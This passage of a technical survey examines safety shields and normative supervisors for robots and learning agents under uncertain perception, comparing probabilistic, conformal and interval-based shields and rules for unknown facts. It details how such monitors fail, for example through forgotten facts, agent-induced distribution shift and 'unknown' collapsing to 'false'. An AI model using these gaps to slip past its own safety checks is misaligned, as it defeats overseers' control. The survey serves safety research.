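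Training on invited visits would remove the ambiguity, because an invited robot is penalized in the shop but not in the flat, and only the correct labeling predicts both. The 10,000 tasks of Pannacci and colleagues help in the same way. A labeling that swaps two items may fit one task but is unlikely to fit thousands that use the items in different orders. Their accuracy figures compare the learned labels with the true ones, so they indicate that the network had mostly found the right concepts.

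Labels are hardest to learn when the robot never enters a forbidden place and so is never penalized, because a network that labels every place "neither" then predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues dealt with this by giving denser rewards for progress. Denser rewards don't help if the rule itself is unknown. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025), training has to find the automaton as well as the labels. The data then can't determine which word a label stands for, because swapping two labels everywhere, in the network and in the automaton, leaves all predictions unchanged. Someone has to look at examples and decide which label, if any, means "private".

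A small set of labeled photographs is therefore worth having even when the rewards seem to be enough. A few labeled pictures of flats would make the swap in the table obvious.

### Asking a pretrained model

A vision-language model has already learned from images and text what many words refer to, so a designer can ask it whether a label holds. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in Traffic Light. They showed it a picture of the road and asked for the colour of the cell containing the car, which appears as a red triangle. They used its answers to track the automaton state across 100 recorded trips and compared the results with those of a classifier trained on true labels. GPT-4o did nearly as well without any training on the game. They did not train an agent to drive with GPT-4o's labels.

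The question was also very narrow, since GPT-4o only had to identify the colour of a cell, not judge whether the car had run a red light.

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, gave a vision-language model a much larger role. They wanted a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to plan long tasks after seeing a few human demonstrations. The model first proposes labels that might matter, often more than a hundred, such as "no objects on top of the table". A search program then keeps the few that help with planning and that the model judges consistently in the demonstrations. In a simulated burger kitchen, the program kept "cooked" and dropped unreliable related labels such as "raw".

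A planner can replace "touching" with "next to" if the model recognises "next to" more reliably, but a designer of norms cannot choose labels this way. A norm about private places needs the label "private", even if the model recognises it badly.

When the robot acts, the model receives the camera images with a list of statements and answers "True", "False" or "Unknown" for each. Several details of the procedure improved the answers:

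- After each action, the model also receives the previous images, the action and its own earlier answers, and has to describe what has changed before it answers again.
- In the simulations, the images carry the names of the objects as written marks.
- During training, the model checks its answers a second time, because it sometimes reasoned from a wrong earlier answer.

Asking about each statement separately would probably have been more accurate, according to the paper, but much slower.

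The system treats "Unknown" as "False". For a planner, the usual harm is a plan that fails. For a supervisor, the effect is the same as missing a label, so the supervisor keeps the robot out if the label is "invited" and lets it in if the label is "private". "Unknown" means that the model cannot tell whether the label applies, and converting it to "False" discards that information before the rules are applied.

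The robot had two real-world tasks. When clearing and wiping a table, it produced a correct plan in all 15 trials, compared with 11 for a vision-language model that planned directly from images and demonstrations. When operating a juicer, it succeeded in 10 of 15 trials, compared with 5 for direct planning. Athalye and colleagues traced every real-world failure, and most of those in simulation, to a wrong label.

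The juicer also shows that a model can fail to recognise a simple spatial fact. The juicer needs one cup under the juice valve and another under the waste valve. Gemini 2.0 Flash could not reliably tell whether a cup was in the right place, whatever name the researchers gave the label, so they eventually marked and labelled the two regions on the table by hand. A building manager can similarly mark private doors with a standard, easily recognised sign, so that the robot needs no general understanding of privacy in that building.

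The researchers supplied "holding" and "hand empty" separately instead of having the model predict them, because the robot's cameras cannot see its own gripper. "Invited" should also be supplied separately, since a message log is a better source for it than a picture of a door.

### Judging norms from images

Colours and cups are visible, but whether something is "harmful", "rude" or "private" also depends on how people judge the situation. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han et al., 2023) introduced NormLens, an early test of whether models make the same judgements as people. It pairs photographs with actions and contains about 10,000 human judgements on 2,000 situations. For example, reading is normally fine, but wrong for someone pictured driving. The models of that time agreed poorly with the human judges.

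*EgoNormia* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,853 videos filmed from the point of view of a person among other people. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action and the reason for it, in matters such as safety, privacy and politeness. In the first version of the paper, the best model scored 45% and humans scored 92%. In a sample of the models' mistakes, most came from misjudging the norm and fewer from misperceiving the video.

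The ASIMOV benchmark, by Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), concerns robots more directly. It tests whether a model recognises undesirable situations generated from robot images and hospital injury reports. The best result, 84.3% agreement, came from a model using a list of written principles generated from such data. A successor, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal and colleagues, 2025), adds generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, to test whether a model notices in time to step in.

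Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The scores also combine recognizing what is in a scene with judging whether it is acceptable, which a supervisor can separate. A model may fail to detect the steering wheel, or it may detect the wheel and still judge the book acceptable.

A designer can separate mistakes in perception from mistakes in applying the norm by testing a model on the same cases twice, first with pictures and then with correct written descriptions. Suppose the model judges 70 of 100 doorways correctly from photographs and 85 from descriptions. About 15 of its 30 mistakes then come from perception, and better images or a better classifier might fix them. The other 15 remain even with the right facts, so better images won't fix them, but more examples of the norm might, or a rule that makes the decision instead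 of the model.

If a model is good at seeing but weak at applying norms, the designer should ask it for visible facts, such as whether there is a nameplate, a doorbell or a reception desk, and let the supervisor's existing constitutive rules derive "private" from them. Li and colleagues' question about the colour of a cell followed this pattern. This method does not work for "harm", as the parcel on the doormat showed, so the designer has to rely on a learned judgement for that label.

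That judgement can be no better than the reference answers it relies on. Human participants in EgoNormia disagreed with the reference answers about one time in twelve. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, and others may arise because the category itself is vague.

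## What can uncertainty estimates guarantee?

A trained classifier gives each label a probability, but the theorem prover in Neufeld's supervisor accepts only facts, and rounding the probabilities to facts discards the uncertainty. Other designs use the probabilities to decide what the agent may do. Researchers have proved guarantees for some of these designs, but the proofs assume conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulation.

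The designs are called shields. A shield blocks actions classified as unsafe before the agent can take them, as Neufeld's supervisor does with forbidden actions. Many shields deal only with chance in an action's outcome, such as the robot's wheels slipping and carrying it over the threshold. Uncertain labels are a different problem because the uncertainty is about which facts hold now. A flat with a hidden sign is already either private or not, and the robot can find out by looking from another angle, whereas it cannot find out in advance whether its wheels will slip.

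### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the label holds. For example, about 80% of the doorways it gives a 0.8 probability of being private should be private, and the same match should hold for every other probability it gives.

Calibration and accuracy are different properties. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 doorways were private. A classifier that gives every doorway a 0.2 probability of being private is perfectly calibrated there, but it doesn't help the robot distinguish private doorways from the others. A classifier can also be right at 95% of doorways and still be badly calibrated, if it assigns a probability of 0.999 to every answer.

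Calibration also depends on where the robot goes, because false alarms make up a larger share of reports where a label is rare, as with the coffee machines. At the 1,000 doorways, the earlier detector was right in 190 of its 230 reports of "private", or 83%. In a shopping street where only 10 in 1,000 doorways are private, the same detector would produce on average 9.5 correct reports and 49.5 false ones per 1,000 doorways, so a doorway it reports as private would have only a 16% probability of being private.

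### Reweighting the agent's choices

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probabilities directly:

1. Neural networks turn the observation into a probability for each fact.
2. Rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability, compute how likely each action is to be safe.
3. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

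As a formula, with π for the original policy and π⁺ for the shielded one:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator P_π(safe | s) is the probability that the original policy picks a safe action.

At the doorway, let "safe" mean that the norms allow the action. Suppose the networks give "private" a probability of 0.8 and "invited" a probability of 0.3. ProbLog treats such facts as independent unless a rule connects them, so the four possible situations have these probabilities:

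| Situation | Probability | Entering |
|---|---|---|
| private, not invited | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | forbidden |
| private, invited | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | allowed |
| not private, not invited | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | allowed |
| not private, invited | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | allowed |

Entering is forbidden with a probability of 0.56 and allowed with a probability of 0.44. Waiting is always allowed. Suppose the robot's policy enters 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time. Multiplying each action's probability under the policy by the probability that it is allowed gives 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.396 for entering and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for waiting. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.80 and 0.20.

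The robot still enters about 80% of the time, although entry is more likely to be forbidden than allowed. Its probability of trespassing falls only from 50% to 45%. The shield has less effect when the policy prefers entering more strongly. A policy that enters 99% of the time still enters 98% of the time after reweighting, and one that always enters is unaffected, because multiplying its zero probability of waiting still gives zero.

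Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original one. If p is the probability that an action is safe, the original policy's safety is the average of p over its choices. After reweighting, safety is the average of p² divided by the average of p, which is at least as large because the average of the squares is never below the square of the average. At the doorway, safety rises from 0.496 to 0.553.

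This guarantee compares the shielded policy with the original one and sets no limit on how often the robot trespasses. It also holds only according to the model's own probabilities. If ivy hides the sign and the network gives "private" a probability of 0.01, the shield leaves the robot's behaviour almost unchanged, even though the theorem still holds.

The assumption of independence also affects the result. If tenants send invitations only to private places, every invitation falls within the 0.8, so entry is forbidden with probability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If invitations go to other places as often as possible given the two numbers, the probability is 0.7. The designer can remove this ambiguity with a rule that gives the probability of an invitation separately for private and other places, but somebody has to estimate those probabilities.

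Because the shield still allows many forbidden entries, Yang and colleagues add a training penalty of −ln P(safe), where P(safe) is the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. At the doorway the penalty is 0.59, and it reaches zero only if the robot always waits. A weight sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. In their tests, weights between 0.1 and 1 worked best, while a weight of 5 sharply reduced the reward and often increased violations.

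They tested the method on three simple games, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid without stepping into fire. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car has to stay off the grass. For comparison, they used a shield that rounds each sensor probability to 0 or 1 and rejects every action that then counts as unsafe. The noisy sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. Averaged over the six versions, the violations during training, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

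| Agent | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding and rejecting | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Reweighting | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| No shield (uses no sensors) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding harms safety even when the sensors are very accurate. The table gives little support for this conclusion, since the rounding shield did no worse with noisy sensors than with perfect ones. The advantage of reweighting must come mostly from something else, probably the way the policy learns. The reweighting shield computes the safety of every available action, so the policy can also learn from actions the agent did not take. Yang and colleagues report the accuracy of their sensors but not their calibration, even though the probabilities in the formula depend on calibration.

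### Reweighting whole manoeuvres

A shield that checks only one step ahead can let the robot into a courtyard whose only other exit leads through a private garden. Yang and colleagues tested shields that look further ahead in Pacman, with extra sensors for more distant cells. Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57. But with four steps, the compiled program was about 3,000 times as large as with one, and a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

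*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by shielding whole manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next intersection", which reinforcement learning researchers call options. The safety of an option is the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways the option may unfold. A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate this number from experience. After each step, the program multiplies the safety of that step by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option and moves the critic's earlier estimate towards the result. If the step was safe with a probability of 0.9 and the critic gives the rest 0.8, the new target is 0.72. The shield then reweights options the same way Yang and colleagues reweight actions.

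They tried this in a simulated city where, during school hours, pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal. On one map, the agent was forced to repeat its last action with a probability of 0.3, to imitate inertia. With the new shield, the agent committed 75% fewer violations than with the one-step version when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 98% fewer when the critic had been trained beforehand. However, they assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the tests covered uncertain outcomes but not wrong labels.

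Multiplying the probabilities for each step can mislead when labels are uncertain. If a robot spends ten steps in a flat and has a 0.44 probability of being allowed there, the product is 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.0003. The flat is the same at every step, though, so the probability that all ten steps are allowed is still 0.44. The error is on the side of caution, but it makes long manoeuvres look far riskier than short ones.

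### Sets that contain the true state

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that does not require a calibrated classifier. It turns the classifier's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For 90%, a common version works like this:

1. Set aside some labeled images that the classifier has not seen in training, say 99.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. A confident correct answer gets a score near 0, a confident mistake a score near 1.
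3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new image, keep every answer that would score 0.80 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So in at least 90 of 100 cases, its score is no higher than the 90th smallest, and the set contains the true answer. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets will be large.

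At the doorway, the set would contain only "private, not invited" (probability 0.56) and "private, invited" (probability 0.24). *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. Entering is forbidden in one of the two states, so the robot has to wait. The reweighted robot, with the same probabilities, enters four times out of five.

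Their shield needs a list of the allowed actions in each state, which they compute as if the agent perceived the state perfectly. For each action, a program computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most λ. A normative supervisor could supply this list instead, since it also maps each set of labels to allowed actions, but the bound below would then need a separate proof.

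For an agent with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and always has at least one allowed action. With λ = 0.01, the bound grows from about 10% after 10 steps to 63% after 100. Reducing λ to 0.001 lowers the 100-step bound to 9.5%. The real risk may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

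Many earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available and don't guarantee a limit on the total risk, because even the safest action may be dangerous. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both keep the total risk below a chosen limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose an agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit is a 50% risk of disaster. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the rooms respects the limit. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room, so to leave all such policies alone it has to allow the disastrous action in both rooms. An agent that chooses that action in both rooms then meets disaster every time.

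### How the agent's own behaviour weakens the coverage guarantee

The bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ does not apply to an agent that perceives the state through a classifier. For such an agent, Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove the weaker claim that each action the shield permits is probably safe when the agent takes it. They could not, because the labeled images did not come from the agent's own operation.

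Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over images like those used to set the threshold. Suppose 80% of those images show public places and 20% show private ones. If the prediction sets contain the true label for every public place but only half of the private ones, average coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, which meets a 90% target. If the robot then delivers mostly to flats, coverage falls towards 50%, and the failing sets omit "private", which lets the robot in.

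The agent causes such a shift even when its surroundings stay the same, because its earlier actions determine what it sees next, and the shield changes those actions. A robot that looks for shortcuts during training can also drift towards the courtyards whose signs the classifier misses, as in the earlier example, and these courtyards were rare among the labeled images.

As a remedy, Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new labeled images with the shielded agent, recomputing the threshold, and repeating, but they leave testing this to future work. The process may not settle, because each round changes the shield, which changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the images. Some versions of conformal prediction also correct for some kinds of shift.

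The case study concerned an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for the aircraft, and its camera took 5,500 pictures from random positions. The classifier had to recognise 15 states, which combined five sideways positions with three headings. At 99% and 99.5% coverage, the agent left the taxiway less often than at 95%, but it got stuck more often, meaning that the shield allowed no action. Compared with an agent whose shield treated the classifier's output as correct, it sometimes completed more runs at 95% coverage but completed fewer at the higher settings.

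### Confidence intervals for the error rates

The detector in the shopping street had the same error rates as before, although the meaning of its reports had changed. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield on this observation. They estimate how often the classifier gives each output in each true state, which does not depend on how often the agent visits that state. The shield then works as follows:

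1. From labeled data, it computes a confidence interval for every one of these rates.
2. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state, given everything the agent has done and observed so far.
3. After each action and each new output, it updates the limits, using the known effects of the action and every error rate inside the intervals.
4. It permits an action only if the action is allowed with a probability of at least β under the worst belief within the limits.

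The width of the intervals depends on the amount of data. If the classifier missed none of 50 private doorways, the 95% interval for its true miss rate extends from zero to about 7%. With 500 doorways and no misses, it extends to 0.7%. All the intervals also have to contain the true rates at the same time. The taxiing model has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 possible outputs, which gives 256 rates. To be 95% sure of all of them, the designer can require 99.98% confidence for each. At that level, the interval for the 50 doorways extends to 17%.

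Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states and an action that is safe in only one of them. In doorway terms, the place is private, and the current belief in an invitation lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier now reports "invited". It does so in 70% to 90% of cases with an invitation and in 20% to 40% of cases without one. Bayes' rule gives the lowest new belief when every number is as unfavourable as possible:

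0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

The highest possible belief is 0.87. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would compute a single belief of 0.73, so with β = 0.7 it would let the robot in, while the interval shield would not.

The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes unmanageable because each step multiplies the number of extreme cases. The shield therefore stores only limits for each state, which it finds by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem. Because these limits always enclose the exact set, the simplification can block some acceptable actions, but it can't let through an action that should be blocked.

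The resulting guarantee has two layers. The first is the confidence that all the intervals contain the true error rates, for instance 95%. If they do, an agent that starts in the safe region stays there for H steps with a probability of at least

(βγ)^H

Here γ is the lowest probability that an allowed action keeps the agent in the safe region. In the experiments γ was 1, so only β affected the guarantee. With β = 0.9, the agent is guaranteed at least a 12% chance of avoiding failure over the 20 steps of the taxiing task, while 74.5% of the test runs avoided it. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require β of about 0.9995, and few actions meet that threshold when the labels are uncertain.

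Using separate error rates for each state protects the shield against changes in how often the agent visits each state, but not against changes within a state. If "private" covers both doors with a clear sign and doors behind ivy, its miss rate is an average over the two, and a robot that learns to prefer the ivy doors will raise it. Listing "private behind ivy" as a separate state would solve this, provided that somebody thought of it and collected examples. The intervals account for limited data, but the true rates may lie outside them if the robot moves to a building with darker corridors. The update also treats each new reading as independent evidence, which is wrong when the readings are ten photographs of the same faded note.

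### What the shields achieved in four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields in four simulated tasks. The taxiing task used error data from a real vision system for taxiing. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a small grid and gets only 3 different outputs for 50 states. CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, has 82 states and 82 outputs. In Refuel, which has 344 states, the agent must not crash or run out of fuel, and the experimenters hid the information about both dangers.

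The experiments compared the interval shield with four others. One uses only the latest output, one keeps a single belief, and one tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of intervals to reduce computation. The fourth, a support-based shield, ignores probabilities and permits only actions that are safe in every state that remains possible. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, with 200 runs per entry and each shield at the setting where it failed least. The other runs finished safely.

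| Shield | Taxiing | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too costly |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Interval beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too costly | too costly |

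In the first two tasks, the shields with the lowest failure rates stopped the agent in more than nine runs out of ten, so it rarely had the chance to fail. Among the shields that left the agent usable, the interval shield failed least in taxiing. In Obstacle, it also failed much less often than the single-belief shield, but it finished only 14% of its runs, compared with 31.5% for the single-belief shield. CartPole shows that these methods are unnecessary when one output nearly identifies the state.

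The single belief does better, however, if the aim is to finish as many runs as possible. With its best setting for that purpose, it finished 63% of the taxiing runs safely, compared with 53% for the interval shield. A further taxiing test used error rates chosen from within the intervals to cause as much harm as possible. The gap in failures narrowed, with the interval shield failing in 27% of runs and the single belief in 29.5%, but the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single belief in only 0.5%. The case for intervals is therefore strongest where a failure is much worse than a halt.

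Even the interval shield failed in a quarter of the taxiing runs. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mainly to the task, because one noisy image could come from several positions and a shield can't recover information missing from the image.

Computing time also differs greatly. For one decision in the taxiing task, the single belief took 9.4 microseconds, the sampled beliefs 21 milliseconds and the interval shield 83 milliseconds. A delivery robot can easily wait that long at a door. The number of states is the greater obstacle, because the interval shield was practical with 50 states and impractical with 82. Seven independent yes-or-no labels already make 128 combinations, before counting the robot's positions.

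Scarbro and Mangal also ran the conformal shield on a taxiing task with simulated images. At its most cautious setting, it failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished 2%. At its most permissive setting, it finished 25% and failed in 75%. With the single belief, 38% of runs finished. The conformal shield uses only the current image and gives every state in its set equal weight, however unlikely the state is. The comparison assumed that the test images resembled those used to set the threshold, so it did not measure the damage from the agent's own behaviour. That damage is the main argument for working with error rates instead.

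None of these tests involved norms with exceptions. Their rules were like "do not leave the taxiway", and every uncertain fact was a position or something similar that the simulator could check.

### Missing facts and disputed labels

All these shields divide the probability among a fixed list of possibilities. At the doorway, the probabilities of the four combinations of "private" and "invited" add up to 100%, which leaves none for a fact that the designer forgot. Suppose an alarm is sounding in the public library, where entry during an alarm is forbidden, but "alarm" is not on the list. The classifier correctly gives "private" a probability near zero. Reweighting then leaves the policy unchanged, the conformal set contains only "not private, not invited", and the interval for "private" is narrow and low. The robot enters under every design, and this violates no theorem because the theorems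 cover only the facts on the list. More labeled data would only narrow the intervals further.

Yang and colleagues' Car Racing game contains a milder case. The shield had facts about where the grass was but none about the car's speed, which determines whether braking comes too late. Even with perfect sensors, the shield that rounds and rejects caused 18% more violations than no shield.

The other gap is that these methods need a correct answer for every example, which may not exist for a case such as the shared stairwell of a block of flats. Conformal prediction scores each image against its true answer, the interval shield counts the classifier's mistakes in each true state, and calibration compares probabilities with how often the label really holds.

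Suppose 60 of 100 residents call the stairwell private. If the image labels record only the majority view, they leave out the disagreement, and a well-trained classifier gives "private" a probability near 1. If each label records one resident's answer, the classifier gives about 0.6, which is calibrated to those answers. The reweighting formula then treats the 0.6 as doubt about a hidden fact, just as it would if the 0.6 came from a blurred photograph of a door sign. A closer look could make the sign readable, but it would not settle the residents' disagreement.

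## What should a supervisor do when it does not know?

Suppose the robot reaches a door with no sign. The building plan has no entry for the door, and the message log is not responding. No uncertainty estimate can settle whether the place is private, but the supervisor must still either let the robot in or keep it out. Lawyers face a related problem when someone does something that no law mentions, and they have two opposite rules for it.

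### Two closing rules

Under the permissive closing rule, whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Criminal law follows this rule, since courts may convict people only of acts that the law had already made crimes. Under the strict closing rule, whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Many legal systems apply this rule to public authorities, so the police, for example, need a legal basis to search a house.

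Neufeld's supervisor follows the permissive rule because it uses weak permissions. The robot therefore enters through the unmarked door, since the label "private" is missing there.

*Closure*, a book chapter on how people learn rules, argues that someone who learns rules as a list of prohibitions has reason to infer that anything missing from the list is allowed. If a building manager lists six forbidden rooms, she presumably doesn't mind the robot entering a seventh. But the label "private" is missing at the unmarked door because no sensor or record supplied it, not because someone decided to leave it out. Its absence is therefore weak evidence at best that the place is public.

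The permissive rule also cannot guarantee a complete legal order. The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin showed this, as *Mind the (Legal) Gap* recounts. If "permitted" only means "not forbidden", the rule is true of any set of norms, even an empty one, and adds nothing. If it means strong permission, the rule is one more norm, which someone has to adopt and could have rejected. The designer of a supervisor therefore has to choose a closing rule and defend the mistakes that follow from it.

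The strict rule needs an express permission for places like the library, and it protects the tenant only if that permission depends on something the labeling function has to detect, such as a "public" label for places with a reception desk or posted opening hours. The obvious permission, "if a place is not private, the robot may enter", does not protect the tenant. The "private" label is missing at the unmarked door, so the supervisor starts from the fact "not private", which triggers the permission, and the robot goes in just as it did under the permissive rule.

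### A third truth value

The supervisor could avoid this trap if each label could be true, false or unknown. The American logician Stephen Kleene worked out how such values combine. "A and B" is false as soon as one part is false, true if both parts are true, and otherwise unknown. The negation of an unknown statement is also unknown. At the doorway, entering is forbidden if "private and not invited" is true, which gives nine cases:

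| | Invited | Not invited | Invitation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | allowed | forbidden | unknown |
| Not private | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Unknown whether private | allowed | unknown | unknown |

An unknown label often makes no difference. If the tenant has definitely invited the robot, it doesn't matter whether the place is private. Only three of the nine cases remain undecided, and the designer can apply a closing rule to just those. The strict rule then keeps the robot away from the unmarked door but still lets it into a library that the building plan lists as public.

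Neufeld's supervisor is in effect strict about an unknown invitation and permissive about an unknown "private", and nobody chose this combination.

Kleene's method sometimes returns "unknown" even though the norms give the same verdict whatever the missing fact is. Suppose one rule forbids leaving parcels at private doors, because tenants want them in person, and another forbids leaving them at public doors, because of theft. The robot may not leave a parcel at either kind of door, but if "private" is unknown, so is "not private", and the method returns "unknown". A supervisor can avoid this by trying every combination of values for the unknown labels and comparing the verdicts. With k unknown labels this takes 2^k checks, or 1,024 for ten labels. Neufeld's table of stored verdicts would make each check a quick lookup, and the theorem prover would not need to change.

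Designers also have to make sure that no earlier step converts "unknown" to "false", as happened in Athalye and colleagues' system. If the message log fails to respond, the result should be "invitation unknown". A working log that contains no invitation supports "not invited" only if tenants always use the log for invitations.

### A threshold from the two costs

"Unknown" covers both a 2% and a 60% chance that entry is forbidden. If the labeling function supplies calibrated probabilities, the supervisor can weigh the risk of allowing a forbidden entry against the risk of blocking a permitted one.

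Let p be the probability that the norms forbid the act, given all the evidence. Let v be the cost of a wrong permission and w the cost of a wrong refusal. Allowing the act has an expected cost of p · v, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · w. Allowing is cheaper if

p · v < (1 − p) · w

which is the same as

p < w / (w + v)

If a trespass is 99 times as bad as a missed delivery, then v = 99 and w = 1, and the supervisor should allow entry only if p is below 1%.

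The earlier example of 1,000 doorways shows how demanding this is. With the error rates assumed there, the labeling function's four possible outputs correspond to these probabilities:

| Labels reported | Doorways | Probability that entry is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| none | 754 | 1.2% |
| invited | 16 | 1.1% |
| private, invited | 19 | 17.6% |
| private | 211 | 79.6% |

With a 1% threshold, the robot enters nowhere, not even the libraries, and the supervisor makes 820 wrong refusals. This is still the best policy if a trespass is 99 times as bad as a missed delivery. Entering wherever the function does not report "private" would cause 9 trespasses and 59 wrong refusals, which together are as bad as 950 wrong refusals. If a trespass is only 49 times as bad as a missed delivery, the threshold rises to 2%, and the robot should enter at the 770 doorways in the first two rows.

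Neufeld's supervisor would also let the robot in when the labels are "private" and "invited". This is the best policy only if a wrong permission is between about a quarter as bad and 4.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A designer who treats labels as facts has in effect assumed this, probably without noticing.

Telling a probability of 1.2% from one of 0.9% takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that entry is forbidden at fewer than 1% of doorways of a certain kind, someone would have to check about 300 of them and find none where it is forbidden. People can also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Tenants bear most of the harm from a trespass and the delivery company bears much of the loss from a refusal, so the company has a reason to set v too low.

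If there is no evidence about a label, the formula still needs a probability for it. *Collaborative rover-copter path planning and exploration with temporal logic specifications* (2021), in which a ground vehicle and a helicopter drone explore an area together, uses 0.5 when it is unknown whether a cell contains an obstacle. This convention is dangerous for norms with exceptions. Suppose it is unknown whether a place is private and whether any of six exceptions apply. If all seven labels get 0.5 and are independent, the probability that the place is private and no exception applies is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. The robot could then enter even if the limit on the probability of a violation were 1%, although nothing is known about the place. Frequencies are a better starting point where they exist. In the example, only one private place in ten had invited the robot.

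### Presumptions in war

The law of armed conflict has a default for unknown labels but no numerical threshold. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks on civilians and requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and other places normally used for civilian purposes.

This presumption supplies the missing label and leaves the other rules unchanged. If soldiers can't tell whether a man by the road is a fighter, they have to treat him as they would a known civilian. An equivalent presumption at the doorway would treat an unmarked place as private, so the robot would stay out unless invited.

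The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, the government declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In the formula's terms, the government recognised that w can be large too, since soldiers may die if their commander holds fire.

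Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that blocks lethal force by default. It allows force only if no prohibition applies and an obligation requires it, such as a mission order to attack that kind of target. This is stricter than the strict closing rule, under which an express permission would be enough.

The default protects people only when the missing label is one that would justify force. Suppose the labeling function identifies an enemy vehicle but misses the hospital beside it. The obligation to attack then holds, the rule protecting hospitals is not triggered, and the governor allows the shot. To prevent this, the designer would have to presume that a protected building is nearby until something rules it out.

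### Treating every possible state as live

A supervisor can also plan for all possible values of the unknown labels at once. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that does this, without using any probabilities. It works as follows:

1. After every action and observation, a program lists all the states the agent could now be in.
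2. Before the agent starts, a solver finds the "winning" lists. From these, some policy is certain to avoid every bad state and reaches the goal with probability 1.
3. The shield permits an action only if every list that could result from it is also winning.

If glare hides part of a message at the door, the list of possible states might contain "private, invited" and "private, not invited". Entering is a trespass in the second state, so the shield blocks it, however likely the invitation is.

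A shield that only avoids bad states can end up blocking every action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the goal stay reachable. Their shield needs a list of the possible changes of state, but not their probabilities. If the designer leaves out a possible change, such as a tenant withdrawing an invitation by phone, the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

The shield was tested with several learning methods on six small grid tasks. With one of these methods, the agent without a shield violated the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes per task, while the shielded agent never did. The shield also often sped up learning. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 with it.

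Agents can also become too cautious without any shield. In a task with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner the robots never reached. It scored −100, while the best possible score was 991.

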